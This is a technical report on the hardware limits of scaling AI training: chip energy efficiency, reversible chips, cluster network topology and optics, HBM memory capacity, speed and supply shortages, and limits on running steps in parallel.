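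Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also gives about two orders of magnitude for current chip technology, but takes the figure from the same work. It adds that the total would be about six orders of magnitude if chips came close to Landauer's bound.

If chips keep improving at their recent rate, they will reach this ceiling around 2038. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured that rate on 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% a year, the 200-fold gain needed would take about sixteen years, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The date would be about five years earlier or later if the estimated ceiling is wrong by a factor of five.

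Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, much faster than the energy efficiency of chips. If both trends continued, the energy needed for the largest training run would rise about 3.6-fold a year. For the next decade, the slow improvement in chip efficiency therefore probably matters more to a builder than its physical limit.

### Reusing the energy

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer destroys information. An AND gate does this because it outputs 0 for three of its four pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its output, so it has no minimum energy per operation. To save energy in practice, the circuit also has to charge its wires gradually and recover the charge afterwards, which engineers call adiabatic operation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for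 Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents it as a way forward now that conventional chips are approaching their practical limits.

Vaire, a London start-up, tested a chip called Ice River in 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it was the first to combine reversible logic with a power supply on the same chip that swings energy back and forth. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. If a factor of 1.0 means no saving, as the article implies, the adder used about 30% less energy than an ordinary one. However, an adder is a tiny part of a GPU, and nobody has yet trained a large model on reversible chips.

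Reversible chips also save more energy when they run slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. She must mean energy per second, since each chip also does half as much work. A developer could then do the same work with twice as many chips and half the electricity.

At today's prices, a developer who bought a second chip to halve its electricity bill would lose money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so the developer would spend an extra $30,000 to save about $1,500. Reversible chips would have to become far cheaper than current GPUs to be worth buying, unless the developer could not get more power and valued the extra computing enough to pay for it.

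## Wiring hundreds of thousands of chips together

Fast copper links between chips work over a metre or two and rarely run beyond three. So the machine has a copper network inside each rack and a much larger network, mostly of optical fibre, between the racks.

### Copper inside the rack

The GB300 NVL72 is the successor to the GB200 rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 72 GPUs has 18 NVLink ports, each connected to a different one of the rack's 18 switch chips. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch. The 1,296 links between GPUs and switches each need four pairs of copper wires, two for each direction, so about 5,200 thin cables run through the back of the rack.

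A GPU can send 900 GB per second through these cables and receive as much at the same time. Nvidia advertises the sum, 1.8 TB per second. The GPU's connection to other racks carries 100 GB per second each way, a ninth as much.

Copper has a short reach because fast signals fade quickly in it. The current crowds into the surface of the wire, and the insulation absorbs some of the energy. Both losses grow with frequency, so each faster generation of links has a shorter reach. For longer distances engineers use fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the reach of the cheaper "multimode" transceivers at about 50 metres. "Single-mode" ones reach 500 metres to 2 km and can cost 2.5 times as much, and links beyond 2 km cost at least ten times as much.

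Optics also use more power than copper. Patel and Nishball report that one of Nvidia's 64-port switches uses 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 watts with multimode transceivers, a difference of up to 12 watts per port. If the NVL72 used such optics for its internal links, the transceivers at both ends of 1,296 links would draw up to 30 kW, nearly a quarter of what a GB200 rack draws now.

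### Which traffic goes on which links

The two networks differ ninefold in speed, so it matters a lot which traffic goes on which. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a formula for each form of parallelism, counting the numbers that all the GPUs together receive in one training step. For data parallelism it is

2N(D − 1),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of replicas. This is the all-reduce's minimum of 2(D − 1) messages, once for each parameter.

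For tensor parallelism the formula is roughly

8bL√(d × f × T),

where b is the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of blocks in the model (each a pair of matrices), d and f the two dimensions of each matrix, and T the number of GPUs that share it. The square root appears because the GPUs cut each matrix into roughly square tiles and exchange results along the edges. With four times as many tiles, each edge is half as long, so the total length of the edges doubles.

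A hypothetical model shows how much these quantities differ. It has 100 blocks, eight experts per block, d = 16,000 and f = 64,000, which gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 205 billion. A batch of 100 million tokens is shared among 100 replicas, which use 102,400 GPUs in total. Each replica has 1,024 GPUs, split 16 ways by tensor, 8 ways by pipeline and 8 ways by expert. At GB200 speeds and 30% utilisation, the arithmetic takes 0.8 seconds per step. The table assumes two bytes per number, and uses P for the number of pipeline stages and E for the number of expert groups.

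| Form | Numbers received per step | Data per GPU | Time between racks | Time over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2N(D − 1) = 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 GB | 0.06 s | 0.007 s |
| Tensor | 8bL√(d × f × T) = 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 200 GB | 2.0 s | 0.22 s |
| Pipeline | 2bd(P − 1) = 2.2 × 10¹³ | 0.4 GB | 0.004 s | under 0.001 s |
| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(E − 1)/E = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 GB | 0.05 s | 0.006 s |

Tensor traffic would take two and a half times as long as the arithmetic if it ran between racks, but only about a quarter as long over NVLink, so tensor parallelism belongs inside the rack. The other forms of parallelism fit comfortably on the slower network between racks, except for expert parallelism in many recent models. The formula for expert parallelism assumes that each token goes to one expert per block, but these models use eight or so. Their expert traffic would take more than 0.4 seconds between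 racks, over half the step, which is a good reason to keep a model's experts in one rack if they fit.

Message size also matters. In a benchmark that Raffi and colleagues based on Llama 3 70B, the tensor-parallel messages are 34 MB each, while the gradient exchange between replicas moves 4.4 GB per GPU. Propagation delay makes up a larger share of a small message's transfer time, so tensor parallelism needs links that are short as well as fast.

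### How a network of switches grows

No switch has 100,000 ports, so engineers build large networks from layers of small switches. The usual arrangement is a Clos network, which Charles Clos of Bell Labs described in 1953 for telephone exchanges.

Suppose that every switch has k ports. A switch in the bottom layer connects half of them down to GPUs and the other half up, one to each of k/2 switches in the layer above. An upper switch uses all its ports to reach k bottom switches, each with k/2 GPUs, so two layers join

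k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs.

In a three-layer network, the middle switches also use half their ports to connect upwards. A group of k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle switches then connects k²/4 GPUs. Each top switch can connect to k such groups, so the whole network can connect k³/4 GPUs.

For every GPU to communicate at full speed with any other, each layer needs as much capacity upwards as downwards. Each layer therefore adds one link per GPU, so a network with n layers has n links per GPU and, if all of them are optical, 2n transceivers. This gives Patel and Nishball's estimate that four layers need 1.33 times as many transceivers as three. With k ports per switch, the network needs (2n − 1)/k switches per GPU, because every layer below the top needs 2/k and the top needs 1/k. The longest path crosses 2n − 1 switches.

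### The count for 100,000 GPUs

The most capable switches widely used in 2025 handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at the 800 gigabits per second that one GPU needs. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes several such switches. At full bandwidth, two layers of 64-port switches can connect 2,048 GPUs, and three layers can connect 65,536. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needs a fourth layer unless it runs at less than full bandwidth.

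*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, developed by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies. They split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections and build eight separate networks, called planes, each of which reaches every GPU. The same switch then has 512 ports at 100 gigabits instead of 64 at 800. The number of GPUs that two layers of switches can connect grows with the square of the number of ports per switch, so each two-layer plane can connect 131,072 GPUs.

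| For 100,000 GPUs at full bandwidth | One network, 64-port switches | Eight planes, 512-port switches |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 2 |
| Links (800 gigabits or equivalent) | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Transceivers, if all links are optical | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| Switches | about 10,900 | about 4,700 |
| Most switches on a path | 7 | 3 |

Araujo and colleagues compare their design with a three-layer network, rather than a four-layer one, and find that their design needs two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches, as the formulas predict.

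The split has a drawback. An older Ethernet network sends each transfer along a single path, which the switch picks more or less at random. If 32 GPUs each start a transfer and a switch has 32 upward links, about a third of the links carry nothing, while the busiest usually carries three or four transfers and takes that many times as long to finish. In a synchronous run, all the other GPUs then have to wait. Thinner links make these collisions worse, because one large transfer can fill a link by itself.

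Both new designs avoid this by spreading the packets of every transfer over many paths. MRC, the protocol Araujo and colleagues describe, typically gives a transfer 128 to 256 paths across all eight planes. Each packet carries the memory address where its data belong, so packets can arrive in any order. Their engineers have used MRC to train frontier models, and their measurements include a run on 75,000 GPUs.

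Nvidia's version uses hardware in the switches and network cards to choose paths. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reaches 98% of the theoretical data rate, and that latency rises by only 7% when a tenth of the links between switches fail. These are the vendor's results from simulations and test clusters of about a thousand GPUs, although customers run the system on more than a million GPUs in total.

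In June 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody built full-bandwidth networks for the largest clusters, because four layers of switches would cost too much. By 2026 engineers could design a full-bandwidth network of the same size with only two layers.

### Less than full bandwidth

Most training traffic stays within a replica, so a builder can save money by oversubscribing the upper layers of the network. The switches below can then send more than the links above them can carry.

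*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs. Each building has three layers of switches, which join the GPUs of a rack, the racks of a zone and the zones of the building. A mesh of links connects the buildings' top layers. The network is oversubscribed 1:2.8 between zones, and again between buildings, so if every GPU sent data out of its zone at once, each would get a little over a third of its full speed.

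| Where the two GPUs are | Latency, relative to the same rack |
|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 |
| Different racks in one zone | 7 |
| Different zones in one building | 15 |
| Different buildings | 30 |

Meta therefore keeps all the GPUs of a replica in one zone or building, and only the gradient exchange between replicas crosses between buildings. In the invented run, that exchange takes 0.06 seconds at full bandwidth. With an oversubscription of 2.8:1 it would take 0.18 seconds, which fits easily within the backward pass of a little over half a second. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, describes Meta's earlier clusters as zones of 3,072 GPUs with an oversubscription of 7:1. There the exchange would take 0.44 seconds and only just fit. Prometheus lies in between, with an oversubscription of about 4.5:1 above its regional networks.

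In 2023, Meta built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power available in one building (Meta, 2025). It then emptied five existing data-centre buildings and, within months, put 129,000 H100s in them as a single cluster. That is about 26,000 per building, so Meta had to wire the buildings together because one building couldn't supply enough power for the whole cluster.

Microsoft had more freedom at Fairwater because it designed the buildings for AI. They have two storeys, and Microsoft connects racks to those above or below as well as to their neighbours. If one of the three buildings in Wisconsin were square and had its roughly 37,000 square metres on a single floor, a cable running along two walls would be about 385 metres long. With the same area split between two floors, it would be about 280 metres, including the climb.

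Lower cost and better reliability, both of which Microsoft mentions, are probably greater benefits of this layout than lower latency. Shorter cables more often fall within the 50-metre reach of the cheap transceivers. Microsoft also gives latency as a reason for the layout and calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck", but 100 metres less fibre saves only half a microsecond. Khashab and colleagues measured 8 to 9 microseconds for the slowest 1% of messages on their test clusters.

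Microsoft also says Fairwater's two-layer network can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs. With 512-port switches, two layers can join at most 131,072 GPUs at full bandwidth. To connect more, Microsoft would need larger switches, some oversubscription or another layer that joins several such networks.

### Bigger racks

The builder can also enlarge the scale-up domain so that more traffic stays on the fast links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, for a given model and batch, total traffic is lowest if the tensor-parallel groups grow with the square root of the number of GPUs. With a hundred times as many GPUs, the best group size is ten times as large, so a rack of 72 GPUs soon becomes too small.

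Copper cables can connect chips only a few metres apart, so a larger domain has to be denser. Nvidia's planned 600 kW rack would hold 144 GPU packages, twice as many as today's racks, and most of the difficulty shifts from wiring to cooling.

Google built a much larger scale-up domain by doing without layers of switches inside it. It connects its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip is linked to six neighbours. Two chips share each link, so the machine needs three links per chip at any size. Patel and Nishball put the largest such domain at 8,960 chips in 2024.

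In a torus with 8,000 chips, a message to the farthest chip crosses 30 links, and with 100,000 chips it would cross about 70. A message in a three-layer Clos network never crosses more than six. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*, calculated how long common exchanges take on each network, assuming torus links half as fast as Clos links, as in recent hardware. The Clos network finished an all-reduce sooner at most sizes. It was also faster for the exchanges of expert parallelism once more than about 50 chips took part. The torus was always faster when every chip had to collect data from all the others, because each chip can receive on six links at once.

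The result for the all-reduce depends on the method. McClure and colleagues assume that chips pass on the whole message at every stage, but they acknowledge that cutting it into pieces, as the two-round method does, can be more efficient. The torus may therefore do better with large gradients than their comparison suggests.

### Light closer to the chip

In an ordinary switch, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board from the chip to a transceiver at the front panel, and both ends use power to keep it readable. Co-packaged optics convert the signal to light in the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path from tens of centimetres to a few. Builders could then also use fibre for scale-up links, so a scale-up domain would no longer have to fit into one rack.

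Meta expects optics of this type to reduce the power of a rack considerably, but warns that they use more power and are less reliable than electrical signalling. Putting the optics in the package saves power compared with today's separate transceivers, but not compared with a metre of copper. A technician can replace a failed transceiver in minutes, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole switch, unless the lasers sit in separate modules. In September 2025 Meta still described the technology as a matter for research, and said that future versions would have to be more reliable than electrical signalling and possible to manufacture in large numbers.

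Optical circuit switches remove some of the conversions between light and electrical signals. Tiny mirrors inside the switch steer light from one fibre into another, so the switch needs no transceivers of its own and works unchanged when the links become faster. But it can't read the address on a packet, and each fibre connects to only one other until the mirrors move. These fixed connections suit a torus, where each chip keeps the same neighbours for the whole run. Google uses these switches to join racks of 64 TPUs and to divide a large torus into smaller ones for different jobs.

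Switches can also reduce traffic on the links by adding up the gradients on the way. The 2N(D − 1) in the formula for data parallelism is what the GPUs receive if they do all the adding. If the switches do it instead, each GPU sends its gradient once and receives the total once, which roughly halves the traffic. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches could do this in 2024, but Ethernet switches, which Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI now use for their largest clusters, couldn't.

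### What another layer costs

The power figures for the 64-port switch allow a rough estimate for the whole network. That switch handles 25.6 terabits per second, so a 51.2-terabit switch might draw twice as much power, up to 3 kW with its optics. For 100,000 GPUs at full bandwidth, the eight planes would use about 16 MW and the four-layer network about 35 MW, including the transceivers at the GPUs. The racks would draw 183 MW. The network estimates are probably too high, because newer switches use less energy per bit, but they are of the same order as Epoch AI's allowance of 10% for network and other equipment outside the servers.

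Costs follow a similar pattern. If an 800-gigabit transceiver costs $1,000 (a round number, since prices vary widely), the transceivers cost $400 million for the planes and $800 million for the four-layer network. By comparison, the racks cost about $4.2 billion.

Beyond 131,072 GPUs, the planes need a third layer, which adds one link and two transceivers per GPU. These add $2,000, or 5%, to the GPU's share of the rack cost, which is about $42,000. The additional switches cost extra. Three layers of 512-port switches could in theory join 33 million GPUs, though Khashab and colleagues give a more cautious maximum of 16 million. Both figures far exceed the roughly 2.1 million GB200-generation GPUs that would use the first 4.25 GW planned for Ohio. Broadcom began shipping a switch chip with twice the capacity in 2025, and doubling the number of ports quadruples the number of GPUs that two layers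 can join.

The cost per GPU of wiring racks together therefore rises slowly as the machine grows. Each GPU needs one more link only when the machine outgrows its existing network layers, which happens rarely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's ceiling on the size of a run depends much more on delay than on the number of cables.

Distance raises the cost somewhat faster. A square campus of 3.5 square kilometres, the area of the Abilene campus, is almost 1.9 km on each side, so a cable along two sides would exceed the 2 km reach of ordinary single-mode transceivers. The longest links would need equipment that costs at least ten times as much. A builder can reduce the number of these links by oversubscribing the top layer of the network, as Meta does.

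The amount of work is harder to reduce. Connecting 2.1 million GPUs through a three-layer network would take over 12 million transceivers, a large order even for an industry that ships tens of millions of fast ones a year. Technicians then have to install and test the cables. Khashab and colleagues think the network may be the hardest part of a cluster to get running quickly, because optical cables are fragile and dust from the construction site gets into the connectors. Operators switch off the faulty links and start the cluster without them.

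Links also fail later, though apparently less often than people feared. Patel and Nishball calculated that if the link from each GPU lasted five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure after 26 minutes. For a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and switches or cables caused 5.3% of them. With eight GPUs per server, that is one network interruption every two days, or one every sixteen hours at the same rate on 100,000 GPUs. The true rate may be higher, because some of the 9% of interruptions that Meta lists as communication timeouts could also have started in the network. Planes should reduce interruptions further, since a GPU that loses one of its eight connections keeps seven eighths of its bandwidth and the run can continue.

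The edge of the chip sets a firmer physical limit. Electrical connections to neighbouring chips leave a chip mostly along its sides. Doubling a chip's length and width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so computing power grows faster than the room for connections. Meta expects advanced optics to be the only practical way to get more than 3.2 terabits per second through this edge. Network connections also share the edge with connections to the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip, so Meta's designers have to trade network bandwidth against memory.

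## Memory capacity and speed

A model may not fit into the memory of the machine that trains it. Even if it fits, the memory may deliver data too slowly to keep the GPUs busy. A builder may also be unable to buy enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the GPUs.

### What training has to store

During training, the computer stores several other numbers for each parameter. One is the gradient, which the backward pass produces. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, usually keeps two running averages for each parameter to set the size of the next change. Many changes are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them, so the computer also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter in total.

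| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 72 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 | 144 TB |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 | 144 TB |
| Precise copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 | 288 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 288 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 288 TB |
| Total | 16 | 1,152 TB |

The total of about 1.15 petabytes fills the HBM of 6,000 GPUs with 192 GB each, or 83 racks. This model would be about seven times the size Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026.

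Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs again, and their volume grows with the number of tokens. In the earlier hypothetical run, with 1.6 trillion parameters on 102,400 GPUs, each replica processes a million tokens per step. Each block of the model saves 80,000 numbers per token, or 160 kilobytes. Over 100 blocks and a million tokens, activations take up 16 TB per replica, or about 16 GB per GPU. The 16 bytes per parameter add 26 GB per GPU, so the run uses 42 GB of each GPU's 192 GB. Real models need somewhat more, because the example leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.

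If memory runs short, the computer can discard most of the activations and recalculate them during the backward pass. In this example, that would cut them to about 3 GB per GPU but require up to a third more arithmetic.

### Sharding

In the simplest form of data parallelism, every replica stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. Suppose a 1 GW site trains the 72-trillion-parameter model with 100 replicas. Each replica gets 3,700 GPUs but needs the memory of 6,000, so the run can't start.

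Sharding solves this by dividing the stored numbers among GPUs instead of copying them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a 2020 version by Rajbhandari and colleagues for runs that update the parameters between the two rounds of the all-reduce. Each GPU then needs the optimiser's averages and the precise copies only for the parameters it updates. Twelve of the 16 bytes for each parameter are stored only once in the whole machine. Each replica still keeps its own parameters and gradients, but these and its share of the other data fit in the memory of about 1,550 GPUs.

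Developers can also shard the parameters and gradients. Each GPU then fetches a layer's parameters just before using them and discards them afterwards. The model takes up 1.15 petabytes regardless of the number of replicas, but the network has to carry at least 50% more data. With full sharding, the 370,000 GPUs of a 1 GW site could hold more than 4,000 trillion parameters, not counting the memory needed for activations. No developer has nearly enough computing power to train such a model, so memory capacity doesn't limit training at the sizes now planned.

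### How fast the data arrive

Arithmetic intensity is the number of multiply-adds (two FLOP each) a GPU performs for each byte it moves to or from its memory. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second on 8-bit numbers and move 3.35 TB per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it must therefore do about 299 multiply-adds per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity.

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes n³ multiply-adds. At one byte per number, the GPU reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² bytes, provided that it never has to fetch the same number twice. The intensity is

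n³ ÷ 3n² = n ÷ 3,

which reaches 299 when n is about 900. With smaller matrices, the GPU spends part of its time waiting for memory.

Dividing the work among more GPUs makes each GPU's matrices smaller. If eight H100s share a multiplication of 1,800-row matrices, each handles a piece with 900 rows, which is just large enough to keep it busy. If 64 share it, each piece has 450 rows and an intensity of 150, so the GPUs spend half their time waiting for data. The 64 GPUs therefore finish only four times as fast as eight.

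| GPU | 8-bit multiply-adds per second | HBM speed | Multiply-adds needed per byte | Smallest square matrix that keeps it busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.35 TB/s | 299 | about 900 rows |
| GB200 generation (2025) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 TB/s | 313 | about 940 rows |
| Rubin (2026), as announced | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ | 22 TB/s | 398 | about 1,190 rows |

The GB200 generation hardly changed the ratio, because Nvidia raised the speeds of arithmetic and memory by almost the same factor. Rubin makes it about a quarter worse. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) cites press reports claiming that Nvidia has quietly lowered the speed it requires of HBM4, the new generation of memory Rubin uses, which would raise the ratio further.

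In the hypothetical run, if each replica cuts its tokens into 32 portions, a GPU does about 1,760 multiply-adds per byte, more than five times what a GB200 GPU needs to stay busy. With ten times as many replicas and the same batch, the figure drops to about 350, which is barely enough for a GB200 GPU and too low for a Rubin GPU. A developer can avoid this with a larger batch, up to the critical batch size, or with wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a ceiling on the size of a run partly from how far batch size and layer width can increase. At around 100,000 GPUs, though, memory speed shouldn't limit training.

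### Long conversations

Memory speed matters far more once a model serves users. A model generates one token at a time. For a single user, the GPU uses each parameter it reads for only one multiply-add per token, which leaves a GB200 GPU more than 99% idle. Operators therefore process hundreds of conversations together, so that each parameter read from memory serves all of them.

Each conversation also has data that it can't share with other conversations. The computer stores some intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. A large model with 100 layers might store 2,048 one-byte numbers per token in each layer, which comes to about 200 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 20 GB, and one of a million tokens takes up more than all of one GPU's HBM.

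A GB200 rack that serves a 10-trillion-parameter model has almost 9 TB left for these caches, enough for about 430 conversations of 100,000 tokens. A GPU with full memory needs 24 milliseconds to read all of it, so each user gets at most about 40 tokens per second. Some models compress the cache considerably, but users and AI agents keep making their texts longer. Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for memory, because the model's attempts at a task can be as long as any conversation. UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026) lists longer texts, more simultaneous tasks and larger models among the reasons for growing demand at Micron, one of the three large memory makers.

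Training and serving compete for the same chips, but serving makes better use of extra memory capacity. The hypothetical training run leaves more than three quarters of its HBM empty, while each additional gigabyte in a serving rack lets it serve more users.

### Why stacked memory is hard to make

HBM consists of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, that the manufacturer grinds thin and stacks on top of a control chip. Thousands of vertical connections pass through each layer and take up room that could otherwise store data. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so if each layer has a 98% chance of success, a 12-layer stack works 78% of the time and a 16-layer stack 72%. Another factory then mounts the stacks beside the processor with very fine wiring. Some stacks fail in use and interrupt training runs.

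HBM takes more than three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Micron figures in a June research note from S&P Global (2026). The ratio rises with each generation. Samsung attributes the increase to the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, having larger chips that need many more layers of metal wiring (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). A factory that switches to a newer type of HBM may therefore produce fewer bits than before.

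SK hynix, a Korean company that supplies HBM to Nvidia, told investors in October that some customers are moving from 12-layer stacks of memory chips to eight-layer ones to build more AI chips from the same amount of memory, as 董 reports. Twenty-four memory chips make two stacks of 12 or three stacks of eight. A stack's speed depends mainly on its connection to the processor, so the shorter stacks can be about as fast as the taller ones.

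This is a good trade for training, which left part of the capacity unused. The loss matters more for serving. If the GB200 rack had a third less HBM, the model's parameters would still take up 5 TB, and the rack would have room for about 205 long conversations instead of about 430. SK hynix says that larger memory chips in HBM4E can make up for much of the loss.

### The shortage of 2026

HBM was already scarce in 2024. That year, Epoch AI wrote that HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were what limited the supply of AI chips. It expected planned expansion to relieve the shortage by 2030 and thought electricity would limit training first, but by 2026 the shortage had grown worse.

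- In October 2025 SK hynix expected supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025).
- On 30 September 2026 Micron reported that customers had contracted for most of its 2027 HBM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, who expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028".
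- On 28 October SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports. In its quarterly results, SK hynix (2026) forecasts that demand will exceed supply through 2030.
- On 29 October Samsung said it had sold all its HBM for 2027 and expected a tight market through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).

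These companies profit from scarcity, so their forecasts should be read with some caution. SK hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit that quarter. "Sold out" includes sales still under discussion, and signed contracts cover a little over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some demand may also be double-counted if customers who fear a shortage ask all three makers for the same memory, much as developers in Texas request grid connections in several places. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, notes that SK hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

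Still, Micron's customers have backed their requests with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, according to UDN. A shortage through 2028 is more plausible than one through 2030, because the factories needed to end it sooner don't exist yet. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that most of Micron's additional spending is for construction, to speed up factory space for late 2028 and beyond. Samsung likewise doubts that the industry's extra investment in 2027 will add much output in 2028. After 2028, a fall in AI spending could end the shortage well before the new factories do.

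### Slower and shared memory

HBM is the fastest of several kinds of memory in a data centre. How well a slower kind can replace it depends on how often the GPU needs the data.

| Where the data are | Speed for one GPU | Time to read 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 8 TB/s | 0.024 s |
| Elsewhere in the rack, over NVLink | 900 GB/s | 0.2 s |
| In another rack, over the scale-out network | 100 GB/s | 1.9 s |
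| On one fast solid-state drive | about 12 GB/s | 16 s |

Pooled memory is memory that many GPUs share, each taking as much as it needs. It prevents waste when one GPU's memory is full and its neighbour's is half empty, but a GPU can access the pool only as fast as the link between them allows. If a GPU serving a model had to read all its data over the scale-out network, each user would wait about two seconds per token.

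Data that the GPU uses only occasionally can move to slower memory. The optimiser's averages are a good candidate because the computer uses them once per step. With sharding, they and the precise copies take up 0.2 GB per GPU in the hypothetical run, which takes two milliseconds to fetch over the network. A solid-state drive would also be fast enough, but the computer would have to write about 20 TB a day to it for each GPU, and flash memory wears out with repeated writes.

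Operators can also move the caches of paused conversations out of HBM and onto drives. When the user returns, a drive can reload a 20 GB cache in under two seconds, while recalculating it with the hypothetical 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take about 27 seconds of one GPU's time. Micron already ships drives for this purpose, according to Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026). SK hynix is developing HBF, which stacks flash memory in a similar way to HBM. HBF could be suitable for storing the parameters of a finished model, which the GPU reads constantly but never changes.

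These substitutes are also scarce. Manufacturers are converting factory space from flash to DRAM, as Micron explained in an earnings call transcribed by moomoo, and HBM production takes wafers away from ordinary DRAM. Moving data out of HBM therefore eases the tightest part of the shortage but increases demand for other memory.

### Memory or electricity first

Of the three memory limits, only supply holds builders back in 2026. It limits the total number of GPUs available to developers, and only indirectly the size of one machine. In October 2025 SK hynix said that a request from OpenAI alone, made in a letter of intent rather than an order, amounted to more than twice the world's HBM capacity, according to *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025). Even so, a developer with enough money can probably still fill a gigawatt site if it signs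 supply contracts early, leaving its competitors short.

SK hynix's finance chief expects the power that large cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while the DRAM market grows by about 25%, according to 董. A Samsung executive cited by Engadget thinks HBM's share of DRAM production could rise from 20% to nearly 30% in the same year. If these shares are measured in bits, HBM output would grow almost 1.9-fold, nearly as fast as the power supply. But SK hynix says customers already want more than twice as much HBM as it can deliver. On these figures, some developers will have buildings with electricity in 2027 before they have enough GPUs to fill them.

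## Communication delay and steps that cannot run in parallel

Adding GPUs can't shorten a training run indefinitely. It speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel, and some of the work in training has to happen in order.

### Layers and steps

The second layer of a model can't process a token until the first has finished with it, and the backward pass has to return through the layers one by one. Even with pipeline parallelism, each portion of the batch goes through every layer in turn. Training steps also have to run in sequence, because each starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

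In the hypothetical run with 102,400 GPUs, the model has 100 blocks. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two more on the backward pass, so each training step contains a chain of 400. (The multiplications that produce the parameter gradients can be done later, so they are not counted.) If each multiplication in the chain takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

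The arithmetic in this run takes 0.8 seconds per step. Ten times as many GPUs would make the step 9.6 times faster, a hundred times as many would make it 69 times faster, and a thousand times as many only 183 times faster. The gains shrink because the part of the step that the GPUs can't share sets its minimum time, a pattern known as Amdahl's law. The example leaves out bandwidth limits, which would slow the machine much sooner.

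A developer can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps with a larger batch in each. This works well up to a point.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch is an estimate, because the batch is a small sample of the text the model could learn from. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 1, and gradients calculated from single tokens are typically off by 1,000. Averaging partly cancels these random errors, so a batch of b tokens has an error of about 1,000/√b. With 10,000 tokens the error is 10, and the step goes mostly in a random direction. With a million tokens the error is 1, as large as the gradient itself. With 100 million it is 0.1, and a more accurate estimate would hardly change the step.

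In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for how much one step improves the model:

improvement = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + b_noise/b).

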